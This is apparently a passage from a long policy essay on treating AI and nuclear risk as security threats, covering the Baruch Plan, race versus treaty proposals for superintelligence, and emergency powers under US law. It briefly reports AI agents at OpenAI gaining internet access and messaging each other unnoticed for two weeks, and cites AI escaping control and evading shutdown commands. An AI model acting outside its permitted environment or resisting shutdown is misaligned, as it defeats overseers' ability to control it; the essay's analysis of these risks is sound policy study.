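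Craig thinks both governments refused because neither would give up its atomic project without being completely certain that the other had done the same. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that even a 99 per cent guarantee was not enough.

Simple arithmetic shows how that position could be rational. Let *B* be the benefit to a government of a working agreement, *L* the loss if it disarms while its rival secretly arms, and *p* the chance that the rival cheats undetected. Signing is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently if *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). Suppose the government thinks the loss would be 200 times as large as the benefit. Then the chance of cheating must be below 1 in 201, or about 0.5 per cent, so a 99 per cent guarantee is not enough.

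The result depends on whom the government is trying to protect. A government that counted the danger of an arms race to foreigners and future generations, as well as to its own citizens, might value the agreement ten times as highly. The loss would then be only 20 times the benefit, and the government could accept a chance of cheating of up to 1 in 21, or nearly 5 per cent. Two governments with identical information about a rival could therefore disagree about whether to trust it. The figures here are invented, and nobody in 1946 could have estimated the real ones.

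Craig's conclusion is more pessimistic. He argues that neither power would settle for less than absolute assurance, so only a world state with a monopoly of such weapons could have satisfied both. If so, the plan would have failed however its supporters had described it. Sears's account gives persuasion a larger role, and his three conditions also fit 1946. The American monopoly was temporary, so the balance of power was about to change. The spy scandal strengthened officials who distrusted Moscow and weakened scientists such as Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, who founded a committee that May to campaign for international control. Truman was only half convinced of the danger to humanity, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

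The case cannot settle the disagreement, because all of Sears's conditions were unfavourable and Craig's obstacle was also present. Settling it would require a case in which both leaders feared the technology more than each other and the agreement still collapsed over inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention gives Craig some support, though it does not meet that test. The great powers signed it with no inspection system, and one of them cheated on a huge scale.

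### Early disagreement, then dependence

The failure of 1946 does not explain why states still have nuclear weapons eighty years later, when far more people accept that these weapons could destroy civilisation. Matthew Rendall addresses that question in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a *European Journal of International Relations* article that builds on Sears's work.

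Rendall first argues that when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity and whether the threat called for extraordinary measures. By the time most of them recognised the danger, armies, alliances and ideas of national defence depended on the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do, but hard to change by the time they find out.

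Rendall's second point is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but the next one much worse. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, but few name it among their country's biggest problems. The danger seems to them both remote and beyond their control. A politician with a few years in office has similar reasons to leave it alone. Each generation enjoys the benefits of deterrence and passes much of the risk to the next, so relying on deterrence can look reasonable to every generation until it fails.

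Rendall suggests only that the argument might extend to AI. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as people are exposed to them, from transition risks, which end once the transition is over. Living beside a volcano is an example of the first, and crossing a busy road is an example of the second. Writers on AI usually treat superintelligence as a transition risk, assuming that humanity will be out of danger once engineers have made it safe. If so, the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak.

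Rendall doubts the assumption. Making AI safe could take a long time and be messy, more like curing all diseases than curing one, and a solution for one generation of systems might not work for the next. The risk in any one year might then seem tolerable, even though it would be high over decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American researchers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one before, except the top one, which makes the ladder explode and kill everybody. Nobody knows which rung that is. Rendall points out that climbing one more rung might always be tempting, at least to people who care less about the future than the present.

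Other technologies may follow the same course. Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues that uncertainty about a new technology prevents strong international agreements, and that by the time the uncertainty eases, society depends on the technology, which limits what states can achieve.

Companies, armies and ordinary users have already begun to rely on AI while experts still dispute whether it could cause extinction. But they rely on the systems that exist now. No country depends on superintelligence yet, so a government could in principle forbid it without taking anything away from anyone. Such a ban becomes harder if each new system is only a little more capable than the last and customers are waiting for it.

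### Four plans for superintelligence

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length online essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, called for a US government project to build superintelligence before China could. Gideon Futerman, an existential-risk researcher, soon replied, drawing on Sears, that presenting AI as a contest between nations would increase the danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposed that states deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would stop everyone from building superintelligence.

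| | What needs protecting | Main danger | Proposal | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The United States and its allies | China getting superintelligence first | A US government project | A lead long enough to make the system safe |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | States, including from each other | A rival's bid for dominance, or AI in the hands of rogue actors | Threats of sabotage, and control of AI chips | States being able to detect each other's projects |
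| Futerman | Humanity | The race, and superintelligence itself | A moratorium or a shared international project | Great powers coming to fear the technology more than each other |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Humanity | Superintelligence, whoever builds it | A treaty halting development | Inspection and enforcement that states trust |

Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, possibly within months, if they had the time. In his view, going faster now makes it possible to slow down later, because a country with a lead of one or two years could spend six months of it on safety, while a country two months ahead could not.

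Formal models of technology races partly support this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars compare AI with nuclear technology, describes a 2022 model in which races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. But in the same model, spending more on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to release immature systems sooner. A government project could therefore take real precautions and still move too fast.

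Futerman's main objection is that a government that had built its lead by invoking national survival would find it very hard to give up any of that lead. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's attempt at a bomb had failed. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" that turned out to favour the United States. Officials whose job is to win a race tend to keep believing they are in one. Futerman also thinks Aschenbrenner's argument is circular, because he rejects a pause on the grounds that AI is a matter of national security, and defends the national security approach partly by saying that a pause will not work.

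Futerman supports the charge of nationalism by counting words in Aschenbrenner's essay. It uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and it applies "existential" to the race with China more often than to the risk from AI. These counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasises, but the disagreement that matters is about how much engineering work it would take to make superintelligence safe. A lead is valuable if a few months of work would be enough, but if the work would take decades, neither country's lead would be long enough.

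War is a further danger. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. A rival who believed that would have a reason to attack before the project was finished. Historians since Thucydides have seen fear of being overtaken as a cause of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and would make them unsure who was ahead.

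Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the same fear and try to make use of it. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state's AI project threatened to give it dominance, its rivals could spy on the project and sabotage it, for example by cyber attack. Knowing this, no state would expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The rest of their strategy is to keep AI chips away from rogue actors and make enough chips at home. They write that the best way to deal with AI's challenges is "through a national security lens", but if their plan worked, it could also protect humanity as a side effect, because a sabotaged system cannot escape anyone's control.

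The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Sabotage would have to come before the dangerous system existed, so states would need to know how close a foreign project was to building it and agree on how close would justify sabotage. A state that guessed wrong might wreck a commercial data centre and start the conflict it meant to prevent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want their own country to stay competitive, which means continuing to develop much of the technology that its rivals are supposed to see as a threat.

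Each side of a treaty would want to be sure that the other was not cheating, and the same problem defeated the Baruch Plan. But states would negotiate from a more equal position than they did in the time of Acheson and Lilienthal, because no state has superintelligence, whereas in 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. Futerman argues that governments unsure of winning a race to build superintelligence may prefer that nobody try. Futerman also expects the cost of building it to limit the number of competitors, which would make inspection easier. That advantage will shrink if the technology becomes cheaper.

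### The American argument from primacy

The US government has mostly taken the national view. An executive order of January 2025 made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That May, Senator Ted Cruz, chairing a Senate hearing called *Winning the AI Race*, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that America leads China and everyone else. Asked about extinction in September 2026, he again talked about the AI race.

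The reasoning seems to run as follows:

1. The country with the most capable AI will gain a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. China will pursue that advantage whatever the United States does.
3. Rules that slow American companies would reduce their lead.
4. So slowing down endangers the nation.

The first premise, like Trump's slogan, assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that finishes first gains nothing from it, and the argument gives no reason to hurry. The second premise is a forecast about Chinese leaders, and American policy may help make it true, because a government that hears its rival promise dominance has less reason to hold back.

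The third premise holds for only some rules. A requirement to protect AI models from theft might slow a company down but still preserve the American lead. The administration accepted a delay when it made Anthropic take two models offline, so the argument from primacy works mainly against rules from elsewhere, such as Congress, the states or a treaty.

According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), once politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, choices that have several reasonable answers turn into "binary questions of national survival". AI companies have adopted the same language. When the administration asked for advice on its plan for AI, OpenAI urged it to "strengthen American national security", and Google welcomed the goal of dominance. Both companies may believe what they wrote, but they would also benefit from lighter regulation.

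In this case, politicians invoke national survival mainly to persuade the government not to regulate an industry. This exemption from regulation is the exceptional measure, and it helps private companies as much as it helps the state.

### Who speaks for humanity

Sears held that the logic of security stays the same whatever is being protected. Hobson and Corry, who wrote their warning about a global security elite in reply, doubt that politicians can apply the language of security to humanity instead of the nation without carrying over much of its history. They argue that the modern idea of security grew out of institutions built around 1940 to defend sovereign states, and that it depends on a division between "us" and "them". People who plan to secure the planet may therefore assume something like a planetary state without having argued for one.

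They also object to treating humanity as a single thing. In the past, people who called themselves civilised denied that others were fully human, and killed or displaced them in the name of civilisation. Some countries produce far more of the world's extreme risks than others, and some are far more exposed to them, but a speaker who says "we" are all in danger can easily leave that out. They also warn that open-ended precautions on behalf of the whole species could lead to very wide powers, and some proposals already include global surveillance.

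Stalin had a version of this objection to the Baruch Plan in 1946. The plan offered to save mankind through an agency that Westerners would have staffed, and it would have let the United States keep its bombs until the final stage. Craig argues that governments outside the liberal West would likewise see any such arrangement today as American rule and reject it. Hobson and Corry's concern is thus practical as well as moral, because other countries are unlikely to sign a plan that unfairly serves one country's interests in the name of humanity.

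Belfield quotes a September 2020 message in which Sears asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had glossed over differences between people. Sears thought that treating existential risk as a global priority required a truly global discussion.

His research also suggests a partial answer to Hobson and Corry. In his account, no world body can act on humanity's behalf, and the plans that failed did so because great powers refused to give up their freedom of action. An elite that wanted to rule in humanity's name would first have to overcome that refusal. National projects already have the armies, secrecy laws and budgets that such an elite would need. Futerman fears that moving AI into these projects would shut out the public and the scientists who worry about safety, as happened with the bomb. If the concern is a small group secretly making decisions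 for everyone, a secret American project is a more immediate example than a world government.

This does not remove the objection, because a successful treaty would create some authority that does not exist now. A treaty that required inspecting a few large data centres would create far less of it than one that required searching people's computers. A treaty also does not have to rest on a single idea of humanity, because governments that disagree about what makes human life valuable can still agree that they don't want it to end.

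### From national measures to joint ones

Defenders of the national approach also reply that ministers answer to their own voters, and that national security officials may have more influence over a sceptical president than any scientist who appeals to the interests of humanity. If ministers and officials saw uncontrolled AI as a threat to their own country, they might restrain it at home and then want other countries to do the same. Belfield thinks that the nation cannot survive unless humanity does, and concludes that "existential security is national security". On this view, the two referent objects need not compete. Lewis-Jones similarly hopes for a "common security" arrangement, in which the great powers treat their safety as shared.

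One precedent is the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which Belfield suggests Sears should have counted as a success. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles because each feared that the other would respond to better defences by building more weapons, so neither had to put humanity before itself. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States alone, partly because he thought the country did not need them, and the international convention followed in 1972. The United States also banned most aerosol sprays that damage the ozone layer nine years before the Montreal Protocol.

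In these cases, though, the national measures imposed limits. A country that gives up a weapon, or licenses it and lets inspectors in, shows others that restraint is possible and gives them less to fear. The American monopoly on the bomb was a national measure too, and it made agreement harder, because Stalin would not stop while he was behind. Aschenbrenner's project would be more like the monopoly than Nixon's decision.

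Some policies are compatible with both approaches. Protecting AI models from theft helps a country that wants to win, and it also helps stop dangerous systems from spreading. Futerman accepts such measures but thinks governments can adopt them through ordinary politics. Inspecting the largest data centres would also serve both aims. A government could start by inspecting companies on its own territory and later offer a rival the same access in return for access to the rival's companies. It would have to let foreign inspectors in, which is much easier for a country that has not hidden its most advanced work inside a military project.

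## Emergency powers and the case for them

A government that wants to restrain AI on its own territory can pass an ordinary law, but the hearings, amendments and vote may take years. Ministers who think they have only months may look for powers that let them act before they have to explain their decisions.

### What makes a power an emergency power

An emergency power is legal authority to act outside ordinary rules for as long as a declared danger lasts. During a flood, a mayor might order people out of their homes and take over a hotel to house them. She could not do either under ordinary rules, and once the flood ends, the residents go home and the owner gets the hotel back.

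Ordinary regulation can be as forceful as emergency powers. A hygiene inspector who finds rats in a kitchen may close the restaurant on the spot, but she has that authority at all times, general rules limit how she uses it, and the owner can appeal. Permanent security law gives the state unusual powers without a declaration of emergency or an end date. For example, American secrecy rules for atomic weapons have applied in war and peace since 1946.

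An emergency power can become permanent law because nobody ends it. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 as a wartime measure. In December 1950, more than five years after the war, a policeman asked a motorist, Clarence Willcock, for his card, and Willcock refused to show it. The judges upheld his conviction but criticised the police for still using the wartime law, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

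### Schmitt on who decides

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception". By the exception he meant a danger so extreme that normal law cannot deal with it. He reasoned that lawmakers cannot list every such danger beforehand, so somebody has to judge whether one has arrived and what to do about it. In his view, whoever makes that judgement holds the highest authority in the state, even if the constitution assigns that authority to parliament or the people.

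Schmitt wrote under a constitution that let the German president suspend basic rights and rule by decree to restore public order. President Friedrich Ebert used this power more than a hundred times. In February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, President Hindenburg used it at Hitler's request, and his decree remained in force until 1945.

Most countries have tried to regulate emergency powers by law. According to the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* (2022), nine out of ten have constitutions that specify when the government may declare an emergency, which officials may do so and what powers they gain. The US Constitution has no such general clause. Emergency clauses can divide the decision that Schmitt gave to one person, so that a president declares the emergency, a parliament extends it and a court reviews it. Schmitt could reply that they work only while powerful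 people obey them, but the same is true of election law, and few people conclude that law cannot govern elections.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies*, a guide for Congress, sets aside debates about Schmitt as interesting but not useful to legislators. With AI, though, his question of who decides on the exception has practical importance. Everyone in a flooded town can see the water, but perhaps only a few hundred engineers and officials could judge whether a new model was close to escaping human control, and they would rely on tests that the public cannot see. Whoever interpreted those tests would in effect be making Schmitt's decision.

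Unlike a flood, the danger may also have no end date, because people will not forget how to build a dangerous AI system. If the risk ends once engineers have made superintelligence safe, a government could in principle give up its emergency powers. But somebody would first have to certify that the system was safe, and the officials holding the powers would have a reason to delay. If the danger returns with each new generation of systems, as Rendall thinks it might, the emergency would never end, and the "temporary" powers would become permanent security law that no legislature had debated as permanent law.

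### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether states might need extraordinary powers before any disaster has happened. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy, and notes that a technology cannot be un-invented.

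Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which Szilard discovers that anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom thinks that if bombs were easy to make, governments might close physics departments, confiscate window panes and raid private homes, and still lose many cities.

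His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become much better at stopping individuals and at cooperating with one another.
2. Censoring research, restricting materials, deterring offenders and improving people's motives would not reliably prevent this.
3. Very intensive policing could stop individuals, and strong global governance could restrain states.
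4. Both would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning.
5. So there is a reason to build them in advance.

The first premise is the hypothesis itself. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. The argument therefore covers more than existential risks.

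To show what the third premise could involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send a continuous recording, which AI analyses. If the software flags something suspicious, an official watches the recording and can send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system could cover everyone on earth for about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

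Preventive policing would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out an attack that destroyed a city, whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. He also mentions a harder case, in which any one of them could destroy the whole world. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, the police would have to keep the chance of missing each one to about 1 in 800,000 or less. He also considers locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting an attack. After a few cities had been destroyed, he suggests, the public might accept a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent people.

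Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He acknowledges that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and that a world government could fall into the wrong hands, and he "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He concludes only that the hypothesis is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance. He suggests starting with smaller steps, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories. He also explores a surveillance system that governments would build early and mostly leave switched off, but concedes that such "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to activate it.

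In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes the opposite of the first premise, a "Friendly World Hypothesis" on which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire abilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable. Nielsen assumed something like this for most of his life but now has doubts. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off, and said so "as an expert in explosives". Leahy's mistake shows that an expert can miss a danger, but it doesn't indicate how many technologies would make humanity's destruction nearly inevitable.

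Even if the first premise is true, the Panopticon would address only some of the dangers of AI. It might stop a person from using an AI model to make a plague. For loss of control, the people to watch are those who build and run the most advanced systems, and filming everyone else would add very little.

### Huemer's case for a more intrusive state

Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher at the University of Colorado, reached a similar argument from the other end of politics. In a blog post, *The Case for Tyranny* (Huemer, 2020), he called it an important argument against liberty that was hard to answer:

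1. Human extinction would be enormously bad, partly because it would prevent a vast number of future lives.
2. Technology keeps becoming more powerful and cheaper to use, and people can turn almost all of it to harm.
3. So one person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply and easily.
4. Among billions of people, at least one will want to.
5. Banning particular technologies and building defences will not be enough, because nobody can foresee every threat and destruction is easier than protection.
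6. So unless someone finds a better answer, survival may require everyone to be under close watch at all times.

Huemer supports the first premise with a calculation. If humanity lasts another million years with an average population of 8 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years, about 100 trillion people have yet to live. An act with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction this century would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the expected loss falls to 8,000 lives, and few people would accept constant surveillance to prevent that. But Huemer does not need the larger figure, because he thinks that once anyone can destroy the species, somebody will do it the next day, and a near-certain catastrophe is a strong reason to act even if only the living count.

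The third step is more open to doubt because it extrapolates a trend very far and assumes that defences will not keep up. Vaccines, locks and software updates show that they sometimes do. Huemer replies that defence generally loses, which may be true of missiles but not of everything.

He chose the title to attract clicks and admits that it exaggerates what he supports. He says there is no interesting case for concentration camps, banning criticism of the government or abolishing private property. His three options are targeted restrictions, defensive technology and the end of privacy, and he asks readers to suggest a fourth.

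One reader objected that the state has been the best tool for destroying whole peoples. Huemer accepted this but replied that it did not address the danger from deranged individuals. That is true, but watching everybody would require a more powerful state. Huemer wants government officials watched most closely, though he does not explain who could make them submit to surveillance.

### What governments do with emergencies

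In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argue that governments often respond to disasters by using emergency powers to reassert their authority, a response the paper calls the "Stomp Reflex". Greater fear lets a government justify stronger powers, and no fear is greater than that of extinction. Cremer and Kemp cite the Roman Republic and Weimar Germany as political systems that the routine use of emergency powers helped to destroy. Their modern examples include the PATRIOT Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and nuclear weapons, which made the American state more secretive but not necessarily safer.

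They add that officials misjudge how people behave in disasters. Research has found that mass panic is largely a myth, but panic among elites is a real risk. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity and size of the disaster.

That study is suggestive, but a badly run government might both use emergency powers and manage disasters poorly, in which case the powers would not be causing the deaths. Floods and earthquakes also differ from an AI emergency in how much ordinary people can help. Neighbours do much of the rescue work after an earthquake, so a government that orders them off the streets can make things worse, but they could do little to stop an AI system inside a company's data centre.

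The historical examples are stronger evidence, although Congress passed the PATRIOT Act as an ordinary statute, not as a power that would lapse when an emergency ended. Congress gave some of the Act's surveillance provisions an expiry date, but it made most of these permanent in 2006 and extended others until 2020. A country can therefore acquire lasting security powers in an atmosphere of emergency without formally suspending its normal rules.

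Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position when they call mass surveillance his "preferred solution". Their worry about how others might use his work is fairer. The list of policy implications at the start of his article mentions "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", while many of his reservations come much later, and a politician looking for support might read only the list. They also think he gives up too early on stopping dangerous technologies. They cite a 1970s treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research in that field.

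Bostrom's best answer is that if governments wait for proof, the proof may be the catastrophe itself, and nobody can reverse extinction, whereas people can repeal a bad law. But Cremer and Kemp fear "entrenched authoritarianism", and a government that watched everyone through cameras worn around their necks could prevent any repeal. Because either mistake could be permanent, irreversibility alone is a reason to prefer measures that are easy to undo, rather than wider powers. A government can lift a six-month halt on training new models by letting companies start again, but a surveillance network would outlast the reasons for building it and would be available to whoever took office next.

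### Sanders declares an emergency

In his speech to the Senate on 2 December 2026, Sanders said that "in my view AI is a national emergency" and called on Congress to act immediately. Giella reports that he spoke of "a real possibility that AI could escape human control" and threaten humanity's existence. He accepted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He also listed threats to jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. These last threats are serious, but most unfold over years, and emergency powers are a poor way to deal with them.

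Sanders's speech declaring AI a national emergency had no legal effect. Only the president can formally declare one under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders's bill with Casar had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. According to Curi (2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*), Sanders planned to reintroduce it in 2027, when Democrats would control both houses.

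Sanders announced the bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency's rules are in place. The agency would also monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting round a shutdown command. Companies that broke the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

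The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual, as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI about as capable as people across most tasks. A court might therefore find that the ban covered products already on sale, and the bill requires the new agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

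The bill is ordinary legislation, despite the talk of an emergency, and its ban would be permanent. The pause is closer to an emergency measure because it is temporary, but it has no fixed end date. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving the agency without staff, and one who liked AI could shorten it by appointing people who would quickly write weak rules.

### What a presidential declaration would unlock

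A declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president use only the emergency powers that Congress has already written into other laws. Healy's *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* cites research by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, that found more than 130 of these powers. Most require little more than the president's signature on the declaration.

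Congress wrote most US emergency-powers laws for wars, sanctions and natural disasters, so they fit AI awkwardly. The best known is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president respond to a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad by blocking dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. A president could try to use it against a Chinese AI company, but it would be a doubtful basis for stopping a Californian company from training a model.

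| Measure | Who decides | What it allows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | The president | Use of standby powers in other laws | After a year, unless the president renews it |
| IEEPA | The president, after declaring an emergency | Blocking dealings that involve foreign interests | When the emergency ends |
| Defense Production Act | The president, with no declaration | Giving defence contracts priority and requiring information from industry | When Congress lets the powers expire |
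| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, then a new agency | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | The pause ends once the agency has set rules, but the ban is permanent |

President Biden's 2023 order on AI shows how officials can adapt old powers. The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, early in the Korean War, and one part of it lets the government require information from companies about industries important to national defence. Biden used that part to require companies to report on their AI models, including the security measures protecting them. Until officials set a permanent threshold, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It did not allow the government to stop a company from training a model.

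Another part of the same order did use emergency powers. Biden wanted American cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, and for this he relied on a national emergency over cyber attacks that President Obama had declared eight years earlier, in 2015. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Who would hold the powers also matters. If Congress had persuaded Trump to declare the emergency that Sanders described, the powers would have gone to a president who was more worried about losing the AI race than about extinction. He might have used them to speed up data centre construction.

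### Frazier's warning

In October 2026 Frazier warned in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that growing concern about catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers "before any actual emergency occurs". He wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute, but the history of American emergency declarations gives people of other views reason to share his concern.

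*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) describes a period when presidents rarely declared emergencies outside IEEPA, and did so only after sudden events such as the attacks of 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. President Trump broke with this restraint in 2019 by declaring an emergency when Congress would not pay for his border wall, although illegal crossings were near a 40-year low. He said, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin describe many American emergency powers as "near-blank checks" in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

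By December 2026, AI had not caused a disaster comparable to Katrina, but there had been warning signs. A September press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that gained access to the internet and sent one another tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Frazier could reply that the company found the problem and nobody died, to which Bostrom could respond that two weeks might be too long with a more capable system.

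Some lawyers think governments can use emergency powers well. Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, of Berkeley, defended that view in the article "Emergency Powers for Good". Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, objected that this view would excuse presidents who broke the law for causes they thought worthy. Chachko and Linos answered in Notice & Comment, a legal blog, that they were proposing a test for judges in stable democracies, where courts actively review emergency measures and those measures have clear end dates, so their defence depends on how well those safeguards work.

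### Which safeguards would help

The simplest safeguard is a time limit. National emergencies in the United States lapse after a year unless the president renews them, usually with a short notice. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. *The Quickest Way to Democratic Demise*, in *The Fulcrum*, gives a worse example. Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, declared a temporary economic emergency in 2016, then renewed it repeatedly and used it to rule by decree. Repeated renewal would be a particularly severe problem with AI, because an official can always say that the danger has not passed and nobody can prove otherwise.

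Time limits work better when somebody other than the president has to approve the extension. Congress can end an emergency by passing a resolution, but the president can veto it, so in practice opponents may need two-thirds of both houses. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the border emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. It did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but only because President Biden signed a resolution he had opposed. The Cato Institute proposes that an emergency should expire after about 20 days unless Congress votes to continue it, and should then need a new vote every year. A similar bill, the ARTICLE ONE Act, would have allowed 30 days. According to Schmidt's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, the bill passed committees in both houses with a single vote against, but nobody had reintroduced it in the next Congress.

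Under either plan, a president could still act overnight against a dangerous AI system but could not keep the power for years without persuading a majority. This is also the best available answer to Schmitt, because one person would decide on the exception for only a few weeks. The Senate passed the PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1, and neither plan would stop a similarly frightened majority from extending the president's power.

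Courts are better at deciding whether a law grants a power than whether a danger is real. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. In 2025, as Reason reports, the Court of International Trade held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not allow Trump to put tariffs on nearly all imports. The Supreme Court agreed in February 2026, but importers had kept paying during the appeals. In both cases the judges could read a statute or the Constitution and compare it with what the president had done. A judge who had to decide whether an unreleased AI model might escape would depend on experts, many of them working for the company or the government. Courts would probably defer to officials unless Congress had specified what evidence judges should require.

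If a government published its reasons for using emergency powers, judges, legislators and outside scientists could check them. The National Emergencies Act requires a president to publish the declaration and name the powers he will use, but not to produce evidence. With AI, some of the evidence might itself be dangerous, such as instructions for making a pathogen. A government could still publish which test a model had failed and by how much, and show the details to a committee of Congress in private. Without some rule of this kind, officials could also use secrecy to hide a weak case.

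The reasons would be easier to judge if the law defined an emergency in advance. In November 2026 California's government recommended giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown of AI systems in an emergency, and three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act that would let the federal government stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger". The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that neither "emergency" nor "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence would be enough. It suggests that companies watch for concrete signs, such as a model acting outside its test environment. The same signs could serve as legal triggers, but legislators would have to set them carefully. The OpenAI agents had already done something very similar, and if the law had treated any such event as an emergency, the government could have taken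 control because of an incident that hurt nobody.

A narrow law of this kind would largely meet Frazier's objection. Congress would create the power by a normal vote during a calm period, but officials could use it only after a specified event, against a particular system and for a few weeks at a time. The law would also meet part of Bostrom's concern about timing, since nobody would have to draft it during a crisis. It would still not help with a danger that nobody notices in time. The power to shut down a model is useless during the two weeks when its own developer does not know that anything is wrong. Finding such problems early takes routine testing and inspection, which are the job of ordinary regulation.

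## Governments and AI companies: who decides how much risk is acceptable

Inspection works best when inspectors can gather evidence themselves, as a hygiene inspector does when checking a kitchen for rats. But an official who wants to know whether a new AI model is dangerous depends mostly on the company that built it, because the company has the model, most of the test results and many of the people who can interpret them.

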